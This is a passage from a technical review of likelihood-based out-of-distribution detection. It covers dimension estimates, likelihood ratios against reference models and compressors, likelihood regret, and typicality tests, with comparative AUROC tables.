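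A detector that uses dimension has to estimate it for a single input. For a flow, the estimate uses the matrix of derivatives of the map from latent vector to image. The matrix's singular values measure how much the map stretches small steps in different directions. None is exactly zero, because the map is invertible, but a trained flow flattens some directions almost completely. The estimate is the number of singular values above a cutoff τ.

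For a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the input many times and record the direction in which the model would move each noisy copy to make it more likely. These directions point back towards the surface, so together span the directions perpendicular to it. They count the singular values above τ to get the number of perpendicular directions, then subtract that number from n to get the intrinsic dimension.

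No single τ worked well for every dataset, so τ was chosen to make the estimates on training images match those of local principal component analysis, which counts the main directions of variation among an image's nearest neighbours. This calibration needs only familiar data. Local principal component analysis could not replace the model at test time, because an unfamiliar input has no suitable neighbours in the training set.

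The final detector has one threshold for the log-likelihood and one for the estimated dimension, and it flags an input if either value is below its threshold. The results below are areas under the detection curve.

| Trained on | Tested against | Flow, likelihood | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
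| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 | 0.952 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

(Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets.)

Kamkari and colleagues compute the two-threshold figures by trying many pairs of thresholds and keeping the best detection rate at each false-positive rate. These figures are not quite the same as the AUROC used elsewhere, because two thresholds don't put inputs in a single order. Finding the best pair requires labelled unfamiliar data, which a user wouldn't have. Choosing the best pair also keeps the two-threshold figure from falling below the likelihood figure, since a dimension threshold of zero gives back the ordinary rule. The unchanged SVHN rows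 therefore don't show that the second threshold is harmless in practice, where any useful setting would wrongly flag some familiar images.

The improvement on the reversed pairs is much too large to come from choosing the best thresholds. If an image's estimated dimension carried no information about its source, that choice would raise 0.063 only to about 0.5.

The method helps much less against CelebA. Earlier file-size measurements did not separate CelebA from CIFAR-10 either, so a method based on simplicity may have little difference to detect. A normalized autoencoder, an energy-based model designed for detection, reaches 0.887 on this pair. The dimension estimates are also uncertain, because the diffusion estimator gives very different values from established methods on images. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that the detector still works because it needs only the ranking of the estimates.

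### Why likelihood usually works on tables

Kim and colleagues tested how often likelihood fails on tabular data by comparing a normalizing flow with 13 other anomaly detectors on their 47 datasets. They trained each detector on half of the normal records and tested it on the other half plus all the anomalies. The flow was NICE, whose stretching term is the same for every input.

Flow likelihood had the highest mean AUROC, 0.8575, and the best average rank, 3.74. The next best detector, DRL, had 0.8363 and 5.04. Each detector's figures come from the single configuration with the highest mean AUROC over these same datasets, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

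They count likelihood as failing on a dataset if two conditions both hold:

- The share of other detectors with a higher AUROC is greater than β.
- The smallest margin by which any of those detectors wins is greater than γ.

They tried values of β from 8/13 to 12/13 and of γ from 0.3 to 0.6, and found no failures.

The yeast dataset comes closest to the kind of reversal seen in images. The flow's AUROC is 0.4652, its only score below 0.5 on the 47 datasets, so anomalies outscore normal records in about 53% of pairs. Seven of the 13 other detectors do better, a share of 0.54, below even the lowest β. The narrowest win is by 0.0002, far below any γ they tried. Eight of the other detectors also score below 0.5, and the best reaches only 0.6315. By their definition, yeast is a hard dataset and not a failure of likelihood, but it is still a slight reversal as this report uses the word.

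The condition on the smallest margin is a weak point in the definition. Adding one detector that beats the flow slightly would bring that margin close to zero, and the flow would then pass however badly it did against the others. Even the reversal on CIFAR-10 and SVHN would stop counting as a failure if the comparison included a second flow with a slightly higher AUROC. Kim and colleagues also checked the largest margin, which across all 47 datasets is 0.1663, on yeast, so there are still no failures with γ at 0.3. The main finding does not depend on the definition, since the flow's AUROC is below 0.6 on only five datasets.

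They tested whether dimension explains the difference from images by reducing images to a smaller number of roughly independent components and training a flow on those components.

| Trained on | Tested against | 1,024 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.852 |

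Reducing the dimension moves all four AUROCs towards 0.5, which weakens the reversals but eliminates none of them. This shift would be expected if an entropy gap accumulates over fewer coordinates, but removing components also removes information that could separate the datasets, which would have the same effect.

Their second explanation is that features in tables are less correlated. They measure this indirectly by dividing the estimated intrinsic dimension by the number of features, because strongly dependent features leave fewer directions in which the data can vary. The ratio is at most 0.019 for the four image collections they list, compared with 0.70 for magicgamma, a table of telescope measurements, and 0.81 for the waveform dataset. Of the 28 tabular datasets on which the flow ranked third or lower, 82% had a ratio below 0.5. This is weak evidence without the same figure for the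 19 datasets on which the flow ranked first or second.

Both explanations concern the features and leave out the anomalies. If anomalies in tabular data are mostly scattered, irregular records, their entropy may well be higher than that of the normal data. If it is, a perfect model would give them lower scores on average in any number of dimensions.

Kim and colleagues also tested features that pretrained networks had extracted from images and text. Likelihood beat the other deep detectors on nine of ten such datasets, although its AUROC on SVHN features was only 0.584. The CIFAR-10 features had 512 values and an estimated intrinsic dimension of 23, a ratio of 0.045. That ratio is much closer to those of images than to those of most tables, yet likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.953 on the CIFAR-10 features. A low ratio therefore doesn't necessarily make likelihood fail.

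### Modelling learned features instead of pixels

In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on a larger scale. Like Järve and colleagues, they fit a diffusion model to the features that a pretrained network, the encoder, extracts from familiar images. To compute a likelihood, they treat the diffusion model as a continuous flow and add up how much it stretches space along the path from features to noise. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10, but one trained on ResNet-18 features correctly gave SVHN lower likelihoods.

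They then used ImageNet as familiar data and four other image collections as unfamiliar data. The table gives the mean AUROC over the four collections for likelihood and for a simple alternative that measures the distance to nearby training features.

| Encoder | Encoder's training | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Labelled images | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| DINOv2 | No labels | 0.932 | 0.931 |
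| DINO | No labels | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| ResNet-50d | Labelled images | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| BiT | Labelled images | 0.817 | 0.852 |
| MAE | No labels | 0.638 | 0.666 |

With ViT features, likelihood was the best of the methods that didn't use labels. Giving the diffusion model the class predicted by the encoder raised the mean to 0.964, slightly above the 0.962 of ViM, the best competing method. Likelihood did worse with the convolutional encoders, ResNet-50d and BiT. Ding and colleagues suggest that these encoders' longer feature vectors (2,048 values, compared with 768 for ViT) may require a more expressive density model.

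Among the encoders trained without labels, the choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of detector. The same was true when the familiar data were tissue images without tumours and the task was to detect tumours. Likelihood reached 0.894 with features from Uni, an encoder trained on tissue images, but only 0.613 with features from DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs.

Ding and colleagues trained diffusion models of varying quality on DINOv2 features and found that those that fit familiar data better (fewer bits per dimension) were also better detectors. On pixels, however, the fully connected Glow described earlier detected digits better than the convolutional one despite a much worse fit.

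None of this removes the entropy term. If Q_z is the distribution of the unfamiliar features and P_θ is a model of the familiar ones, the average score is still −KL(Q_z‖P_θ) − H[Q_z]. The encoder changes the size of both terms. By the data-processing inequality, however, it can't increase the divergence between the true familiar and unfamiliar distributions, because it can't map identical images to different features.

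With a perfect model in each space, the familiar data's average lead in log-likelihood is KL(Q‖P) + H[Q] − H[P]. An encoder can't increase the divergence, so if the lead is negative for pixels and positive for features, the encoder must have reduced the entropy gap or changed its sign. For trained models, a change in model error could also explain the improvement, and Ding and colleagues' results do not separate these two explanations.

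Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest looking for lower-entropy representations of the data before using likelihood. The average ranking depends on the difference between the two datasets' entropies, so lowering both is not enough to correct it. An encoder that maps all plain images to nearly the same feature vector would give those images very low entropy, and they would score highly if that vector lay where the model's density was high. Le Lan and Dinh point out that even if a representation keeps only the relevant information, a further invertible change of coordinates can give its points any ranking.

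Likelihood can also fall below chance on learned features. With MAE features, its AUROC for detecting iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, was 0.414. Nearest neighbours scored 0.480, and a method that measures how far features fall outside the main directions of the training data scored 0.425. Since all three did worse than chance, the features are a more likely cause than the density model.

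## Subtracting a reference score

A new representation can change the entropy of the unfamiliar data, but the average score still contains that entropy. Subtracting the log-likelihood under a reference model R, with density r, removes it. The detector then flags inputs for which log p_θ(x) − log r(x) is low. This difference is the logarithm of p_θ(x)/r(x), so researchers call such scores likelihood ratios.

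### The identity and the condition for the right order

The decomposition of the average score holds for any density, so it applies to the reference as well as to the model:

E_Q[log r(x)] = −KL(Q‖R) − H[Q]

Subtracting this from the model's average score, −KL(Q‖P_θ) − H[Q], gives

E_Q[log p_θ(x) − log r(x)] = KL(Q‖R) − KL(Q‖P_θ)

Subtracting the reference score cancels the entropy H[Q]. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest that this is why ratio detectors have done well on the pairs of datasets where raw likelihood fails.

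In terms of code lengths, the average ratio is the number of nats per input that the model's code saves over the reference's code. The detector gets the averages in the right order if familiar data save more than unfamiliar data. Writing the identity for P as well and comparing the two gives the full condition:

KL(P‖R) + KL(Q‖P_θ) > KL(Q‖R) + KL(P‖P_θ)

The reference should fit the familiar data badly and the unfamiliar data well, and the model should do the opposite. If the model is perfect, the last term is zero, and the condition holds whenever R fits Q at least as well as it fits P. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem assume roughly this, but nobody can check the assumption in advance because it concerns the unfamiliar data.

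A likelihood ratio also does not depend on the choice of coordinates, and it can still work when the data lie near a thin surface. Both divergences grow without bound as the surface's thickness approaches zero, but their difference equals the difference between two cross-entropies, which can stay finite.

### Raw likelihood is a ratio too

If R is uniform over N possible images, log r(x) is −log N for every image, so subtracting it shifts all scores by the same amount. A detector that uses raw likelihood is therefore a ratio detector with a uniform reference. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, conclude that such a detector's poor results are unsurprising, because the uniform distribution is a poor guess at what unfamiliar data look like. For example, nearly all random strings of characters are gibberish,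 but the unfamiliar text a system receives is usually meaningful.

The identity also holds for a uniform reference, but the entropy returns because the divergence of Q from a uniform distribution is log N − H[Q]. The average ratio is therefore log N − H[Q] − KL(Q‖P_θ). For CIFAR-sized images, log N is 8 bits per dimension, and Glow's average ratio is 4.536 for CIFAR-10 and 5.611 for SVHN. SVHN still scores higher by 1.075, the same gap as with the raw likelihood. Even when H[Q] doesn't appear in the formula, the ratio can still depend on it through KL(Q‖R).

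Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem trace ratio detectors back to Bishop's 1994 paper, the earliest example they know of. Bishop treated unfamiliar inputs as samples from a distribution of their own. If that distribution were known, the ratio of its density q(x) to the familiar density p(x) would be the best possible score, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Suppose the detector is allowed to wrongly flag 5% of familiar inputs. Flagging an input x uses up p(x) of this allowance and catches q(x) of the unfamiliar data, so the detector catches the most by flagging the inputs with the highest q(x)/p(x) first, until the allowance runs out.

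Nobody knows q, so r has to stand in for it. If r equals q and the model is perfect, the average score of familiar data exceeds that of unfamiliar data by KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P), which cannot be negative. The lemma gives no guarantee if r differs from q.

### When the ratio is still reversed

In the earlier Gaussian example, the model matches P = N(0, I) exactly in 3,072 dimensions, and the unfamiliar data come from Q = N(0, 0.25 I). If the reference R is the broader distribution N(0, 4I), then KL(P‖R) and KL(Q‖P_θ) are both 977 nats, and KL(Q‖R) is 2,819. The left side of the condition is 1,955 and the right side is 2,819, so the unfamiliar data still score higher on average, by 864 nats, even though the entropy terms have cancelled.

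If the reference is instead N(0, 0.25 I), which is Q, then KL(P‖R) is 2,479 and KL(Q‖R) is zero. The familiar data now score 3,456 nats higher on average. For a general reference N(0, wI), this difference is 1,152 × (1/w − 1), which is positive only if the reference is narrower than P. As w grows, the reference flattens and the difference approaches −1,152, the result for raw likelihood.

The narrow reference has a disadvantage when the unfamiliar data are broad. The table shows how many nats higher the familiar data score on average. Negative numbers mean the unfamiliar data score higher.

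| Reference | Against narrow data, N(0, 0.25 I) | Against broad data, N(0, 4I) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (raw likelihood) | −1,152 | 4,608 |
| N(0, 4I) | −864 | 3,456 |
| N(0, 0.25 I) | 3,456 | −13,824 |
| Equal mixture of the last two | 1,955 | 3,456 |

Subtracting the narrow reference corrects one reversal but creates another, in a case that raw likelihood had ordered correctly. The mixture orders both cases correctly. More generally, if a reference R gives a share ε of its probability to Q, then KL(Q‖R) is at most log(1/ε). With a perfect model, the order is then right whenever KL(Q‖P) exceeds log(1/ε). This threshold is only 6.9 nats for a share of one thousandth, so a reference can cover many kinds of data and still keep the threshold low for each. A good general reference is therefore a mixture that includes the likely alternatives, and high variance alone is not enough.

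### A reference trained on damaged data

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built the reference score using only the familiar data. They trained a second network of the same design on a copy of the training set in which they had replaced a random share μ of the values in each input with other values. Setting μ to 10% to 20% usually worked well. Some versions also penalised large weights in the second network.

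"Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection" divides an input into a background part and a semantic part, such as the black surround and the garment in a FashionMNIST picture. The reference network is trained on damaged inputs, and the damage destroys the semantic structure but leaves the overall statistics of the background. If both networks predict the background equally well, it cancels out of the ratio and the semantic part decides the score. Entropy plays no part in this argument. In FashionMNIST and MNIST images, the share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with raw likelihood, and pixel-by-pixel maps showed that the background dominated the raw score but not the ratio.

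They first encountered the problem in genetics. A network trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria gave sequences from newly discovered classes about the same likelihoods as sequences from the original ten, and the likelihoods depended heavily on the proportion of G and C in each sequence. The table gives the AUROC for each task.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Raw likelihood | Ratio | Ratio with weight penalty |
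|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.973 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.930 |
| Known bacteria | Bacteria found after 2016 | 0.626 | 0.732 | 0.755 |

The background cannot cancel exactly, because the second network was trained on damaged images. If both networks are otherwise certain of a pixel, the first gives it a probability of 1 and the second 1 − μ. With μ = 0.1, each such pixel adds 0.105 nats to the log ratio, which therefore still favours images with large plain areas. The Gaussian example raises a similar doubt, because adding noise of variance 3 to P produces N(0, 4I), the reference that left the order reversed.

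A comparison by Ren and colleagues suggests that the method's success depends on how the networks behave far from their training data. They also trained a classifier to separate familiar inputs from damaged ones. An ideal classifier would compute log p(x) − log r(x), so with perfect networks the two methods would rank every input identically. In practice, the classifier's AUROC against MNIST was 0.455, and the ratio's was 0.994. Ren and colleagues think the classifier's features detect damage but may not generalise to other unfamiliar inputs.

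The method also needs tuning. Its developers chose the damage rate and the weight penalty using a different unfamiliar dataset, such as pictures of letters for the FashionMNIST model, although they say simulated data can be used instead. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) reports that no way of damaging the inputs worked on all the datasets tested.

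### Compressed length in place of entropy

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) uses an ordinary lossless image compressor as the reference, which requires no second network. It compares the model's negative log-likelihood with the compressed length L(x), the complexity measure described earlier, both in bits per input value.

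A single image has no entropy, so it may seem odd that its file size could correct for entropy. But a detector doesn't need H[Q] for a single image. It needs some quantity −log r(x) whose average over Q contains H[Q], and code length is such a quantity. In a code that a decoder can read without ambiguity, the numbers 2^(−length) add up to at most one over all possible images. The compressor therefore behaves like a probability model with r(x) = 2^(−length), and its average file length over Q is H[Q] + KL(Q‖R) in bits. (If the numbers add up to less than one, every file is longer by the same constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

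Serrà and colleagues justify the choice through Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given input. By a standard theorem, its average over samples from Q differs from H[Q] by at most roughly the length of a program that describes Q. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but any lossless compressor gives an upper bound on it. A real compressor's average code length exceeds H[Q] by the compressor's misfit, KL(Q‖R), which can differ between datasets.

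Compressed file size resembles raw likelihood so closely that either could replace the other. For Glow and PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-likelihood and file size was −0.90 or stronger across many datasets. Against SVHN, file size alone gave an AUROC of 0.077, and Glow's likelihood gave 0.083. The useful information is in the small differences between the two. The table shows the AUROC of Glow's score after subtracting the file size from each of three compressors.

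| Trained on | Tested against | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |

All three compressors remove H[Q] from the average, so the differences between columns must come from how well each compressor fits the images. JPEG2000 is the best of the three on house numbers but no better than chance on handwritten digits.

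These figures are also somewhat too high. Serrà and colleagues took the scores for familiar data from the model's training images, so overfitting helps the detector. When they treated CIFAR-10's own test images as unfamiliar data, Glow with FLIF had an AUROC of 0.618 instead of 0.5. Most of the gain they report from larger models may also come from a change of compressor. They report that doubling the number of layers raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.783 to 0.950 with PNG, but elsewhere they give 0.950 for FLIF, and 0.787 for PNG with a Glow model of that size.

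Later work extends the idea to diffusion models. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that image complexity strongly affects these models' likelihood bound, especially the part that comes from low noise levels. It proposes a complexity-corrected ratio and reports results comparable to the best detectors based on generative models.

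### A reference trained on many kinds of images

Schirrmeister and colleagues trained the reference on 80 Million Tiny Images, a large general collection, and then obtained the model by training a copy of the reference further on the familiar data. The same reference works for any familiar image dataset. It is also close to the mixture in the Gaussian example, because a broad collection probably includes pictures somewhat like the unfamiliar ones.

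They compared this reference with PNG, and with a PixelCNN++ trained on the same general collection. Unlike Serrà and colleagues, they used held-out familiar images. (LSUN is a collection of photographs of scenes.)

| Glow trained on | Tested against | Raw | Minus PNG | Minus general Glow | Minus general PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
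| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.528 | 0.542 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the last row, raw likelihood already works, and subtracting the PNG length makes the detector much worse. Subtracting the narrow Gaussian reference had a similar but stronger effect on broad data. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Serrà and colleagues tested a model trained on SVHN, so their results could not show the failure in the last row.

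The general Glow helps in every row, but only a little in the two comparisons between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These datasets contain similar photographs of different objects, so there may be little entropy gap to correct, and the detector has to rely on differences in content.

A reference model trained on data closer to the test images can do better than a broader one. In a test on brain scans, one type of magnetic resonance image was familiar and three other types were unfamiliar. Raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.533. Subtracting the general photograph model's score raised it to 0.683, and subtracting the score of a model trained on all four types instead raised it to 0.783. However, that last model was trained on examples of the unfamiliar types, which a user would often lack.

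Schirrmeister and colleagues also used the general images as negative examples during training, with a loss that rewards a higher ratio for familiar images than for general ones. The trained model's own likelihood reached 0.955 against SVHN, and subtracting the reference raised it only to 0.986. Against CIFAR-100, the subtraction made no real difference (0.849 before, 0.845 after). The subtraction had little effect because training had already lowered the density it would have corrected.

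### Refitting a VAE to one input

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, found that the earlier ratio scores were much less effective on variational autoencoders (VAEs). They suggest this is partly because a VAE's average likelihoods differ less between datasets. In their tests, SVHN's average log-likelihood exceeded CIFAR-10's by 0.49 bits per dimension under a VAE and by 1.40 under Glow.

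Likelihood regret compares a VAE with a version of itself refitted to the input being tested. The method holds the decoder fixed and adjusts the encoder's distribution q(z|x) until the likelihood bound for that input stops improving. The regret is the total improvement, and a high value flags the input as out-of-distribution. A trained encoder should already be nearly right for familiar inputs, so refitting should improve the bound only slightly. Refitting the whole network would not work as well, because a flexible decoder could fit almost any single image.

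On 1,000 test images from each dataset, regret raised the AUROC from 0.165 to 0.999 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.161 to 0.876 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. It needs no reference data but requires an optimisation for every input.

Xiao and colleagues describe regret as a likelihood ratio, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem include it among the scores that control for entropy. But the refitted version changes with each input, so there is no fixed density r and the ratio identity does not apply. A VAE's bound falls short of log p_θ(x) by exactly the divergence between q(z|x) and the true distribution of hidden vectors given x. Both bounds in the regret fall short of the same log p_θ(x), so it cancels for every single input:

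regret = encoder's shortfall − shortfall after refitting

This removes the entropy but also KL(Q‖P_θ). The remaining score measures how badly the encoder handles the input. Xiao and colleagues estimate both likelihoods with a tighter bound that averages over several samples of z. With enough samples, both estimates would normally converge to log p_θ(x), and the regret would shrink to zero. The method therefore works because the bound is loose, which earlier seemed to be only a defect of VAEs.

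### Base and fine-tuned language models

Developers usually train a base language model on a vast range of text and then fine-tune it on a narrower collection. In a 2025 conference paper, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues use the fine-tuned model as P_θ and the base model as the reference R. The log-likelihood ratio measures how much fine-tuning has raised the log-likelihood of a text, and the detector flags texts whose log-likelihood rose only slightly or fell. Anyone who has both models can compute this ratio without further training.

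The ratio from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an AUROC of 1.000 against each of three other text collections when the familiar data were posts from 20 Newsgroups, a set of online discussion groups. Raw likelihood had 0.008 and 0.063 against two collections of short passages and 0.755 against longer film reviews. Text length probably explains much of this, because a log-likelihood is a sum over words and short texts have fewer terms. The raw figures seem, from the paper's notation, to come from the base model, so they do not show how the fine-tuned model would do alone. An earlier method based on distances between features scored 0.990 or more on all three collections, so these tests are too easy to show which detector is better.

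Short questions contain too few words for a likelihood ratio to work well. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues therefore had a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems answer each question, then scored the question and answer together. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the model pointlessly calculated percentages, an answer that is easier to recognise as unfamiliar than the question alone. The method improved detection on some kinds of short question.

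The method also gave good results on spam detection without any examples of spam. Fine-tuning the reference on spam made it competitive with dedicated spam detectors, as expected from the Neyman–Pearson argument, since fine-tuning moves R towards the true Q. The method appears to depend on scale, because Jin and colleagues had earlier found the same ratio inferior to a contrastive method when the models were smaller.

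### Do the two models cancel each other's errors?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to model error, and they explain the success of ratios differently. A reference that is also a trained generative model may put too much density on the same unfamiliar images as the main model does. Subtracting one score from the other then cancels the shared error.

The earlier example of stray probability shows how this could work. If the entropy gap is 1,000 nats, a model that is correct except for a stray share of 10^−100 on Q scores unfamiliar data 770 nats higher on average than familiar data. Suppose the reference puts the same share on Q and the rest of its probability on a distribution that fits P imperfectly. The two densities are then equal on every unfamiliar input, so the log ratio is zero. On familiar inputs the log ratio is positive on average, because the model fits them better than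 the reference does. The log ratio therefore scores familiar data higher on average, even though both models are wrong about Q.

This explanation is compatible with the identity, because a shared error changes KL(Q‖P_θ) and KL(Q‖R) by the same amount. Changing the reference should distinguish the two explanations, since H[Q] cancels with any reference but an error cancels only if the reference shares it.

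Schirrmeister and colleagues' results are evidence against an explanation based on entropy alone. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, changing the reference model from Glow to PixelCNN++ lowers the AUROC against SVHN from 0.939 to 0.166, even though H[Q] cancels in both cases. They recommend using the same architecture for both models so that the two share the same biases.

Shared error cannot be the whole explanation either, because PNG involves no training and still raises the AUROC from 0.088 to 0.754. Pairing a weaker model with a stronger reference fails, but the opposite mismatch works well. PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 has an AUROC of 0.948 with the weaker general Glow as its reference, compared with 0.944 with the general PixelCNN++.

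The full condition explains this asymmetry. Schirrmeister and colleagues report that the general PixelCNN++ needs far fewer bits than Glow for CIFAR images, and that its advantage is smaller for SVHN. When PixelCNN++ is the reference for Glow, KL(P‖R) is therefore small while Glow's error, KL(P‖P_θ), is large. The familiar CIFAR images then have lower ratios than the SVHN house numbers. A user can check part of this condition before deployment by comparing the two models' likelihoods on held-out familiar data. If the reference's likelihood is higher, the user has reason to distrust the ratio.

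### What a single ratio can miss

A reference that works well for one kind of unfamiliar data can be useless for another. In the Gaussian example, any reference of the form N(0, wI) gives a ratio that depends only on an input's distance from the origin. The correlated pairs described earlier have the same average squared distance as the familiar data, so their average ratio is the same. Subtracting the score under N(0, 0.25 I) separates the narrow data almost perfectly but leaves detection of the correlated pairs near chance.

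Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, for essentially any score that reduces an input to one number, some unfamiliar distribution exists that the score detects no better than chance, even if it uses exact knowledge of P. A ratio is the best score against the alternative it assumes, but it loses power against others. They conclude that comparing ratios is useful only after researchers specify which unfamiliar distributions matter.

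Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, respond to this limitation by using many likelihoods. They criticise ratios, complexity corrections and likelihood regret for relying on one or a few numbers from the whole model. A probabilistic circuit builds a distribution from simple ones by repeatedly mixing and multiplying them, so each node is a probability distribution over some of the variables. Their detector averages the likelihoods at many nodes over a batch of inputs and compares the averages with their expected values under the circuit, which it can calculate exactly.

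They report better detection than with the circuit's overall likelihood on tabular data and MNIST. The method still misses any distribution that matches the expected values at all the chosen nodes, and it currently works only for discrete variables. It also tests a whole batch at once, so unlike a likelihood ratio, it cannot be used to reject a single input.

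## Testing for typical rather than high likelihood

The typicality test needs only the original model, without the second score that a ratio detector subtracts. It flags inputs whose log-likelihood is far from the training average in either direction, so it can flag images of house numbers for scoring too high.

### Density, volume and the typical set

An input x is typical of P if −log p(x) is close to its average, which is the entropy:

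|−log p(x) − H[P]| ≤ ε

where ε is a chosen tolerance. For the standard Gaussian in n dimensions, the left side is half the difference between |x|² and n. Typical inputs therefore lie in the thin shell described earlier, near radius √n, or 55.4 when n is 3,072. At the mode, which is the origin, −log p(x) is 1,536 nats below the average, or 39 standard deviations.

Samples almost never fall near the mode because there is so little volume there. If two thin shells have equal thickness, one at radius 55.4 and the other at half that radius, the density on the inner shell is higher by a factor of e^1,152, but its volume is smaller by a factor of about e^2,129. The inner shell therefore holds only about e^−977 times as much probability. In the earlier example of a Gaussian with half the standard deviation, 1,152 was the likelihood lead, 2,129 the entropy gap and 977 the divergence.

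In the textbook definition, a sequence of independent draws is typical if its average −log p(x) is close to the entropy of the distribution. For a long enough sequence, the typical set holds nearly all the probability. This guarantee does not apply to a single image, which is a sequence of length one. A single draw from the Gaussian is still almost always typical because its many coordinates, unlike the pixels of a photograph, are independent and so form a long sequence themselves.

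### A test for batches

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned the definition into a test for a batch of M inputs that all come from the same source. It has four steps:

1. Average −log p_θ(x) over the training set.
2. Draw 50 batches of M images, with replacement, from held-out familiar data. Record how far each batch's average lies from the training average, ignoring the sign.
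3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances, which with 50 batches is close to the largest.
4. Flag a new batch if its average lies further from the training average than the threshold.

The model's typical set is centred on the model's own entropy, which one could estimate from images that the model generates. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this, but the training average usually worked better, so in practice the test compares new data with the training data rather than with the model's samples. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the version based on generated images flagged no batches of NotMNIST, a collection of letters, even at M = 25, while the version based on the training average flagged all of them.

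The table shows the share of batches flagged in these 2019 experiments. The test wrongly flagged at most 5% of familiar batches in these settings.

| Model and training data | Batches from | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
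| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.08 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Larger batches help because averaging over M inputs divides the random variation by √M but leaves the gap between the datasets unchanged. However, a system that must accept or reject one input at a time has no batch to average. Mixed batches are also a problem because if one input in ten is unfamiliar, the average moves by only a tenth of the gap.

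For some pairs of datasets, larger batches barely help. PixelCNN gave clothing images and NotMNIST letters almost identical likelihood distributions. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even at M = 150. When Glow was trained on CelebA, CIFAR images had an average likelihood closer to the training average than held-out faces did, so no threshold could flag the CIFAR images without also flagging the faces. The PixelCNN and VAE likelihoods overlapped less on this pair, so the difficulty depends on the model as well as the data.

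Nalisnick and colleagues also tried a version of the test that measures how far a flow's latent vector lies from the shell of radius √n. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only 9% of SVHN batches at M = 2 and 35% at M = 25. This version leaves out the stretching term, which accounts for much of SVHN's high likelihood under Glow.

### When divergence and entropy cancel

As M grows, the average of −log p_θ(x) over a batch from Q approaches KL(Q‖P_θ) + H[Q]. The training average is approximately KL(P‖P_θ) + H[P], apart from overfitting. The distance between them therefore approaches

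|KL(Q‖P_θ) − KL(P‖P_θ) − (H[P] − H[Q])|

The typicality test's score still depends on both divergence and entropy, but its result doesn't depend on which dataset has the higher likelihood. Raw likelihood ranks out-of-distribution data higher on average when the entropy gap exceeds the difference in fit. The typicality test fails when the gap and the difference are nearly equal, because the two datasets then have almost the same average log-likelihood.

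A Gaussian example shows how different P and Q can be when this happens. Let P be N(0, I) in 3,072 dimensions, and let the model match P exactly. Let Q be a zero-mean Gaussian with variance 1.9 in half the coordinates and 0.1 in the rest. All values are in nats.

| | Familiar data, P | Unfamiliar data, Q |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 4,359 | 3,084 |
| Divergence from the model | 0 | 1,275 |
| Average of −log p(x) | 4,359 | 4,359 |
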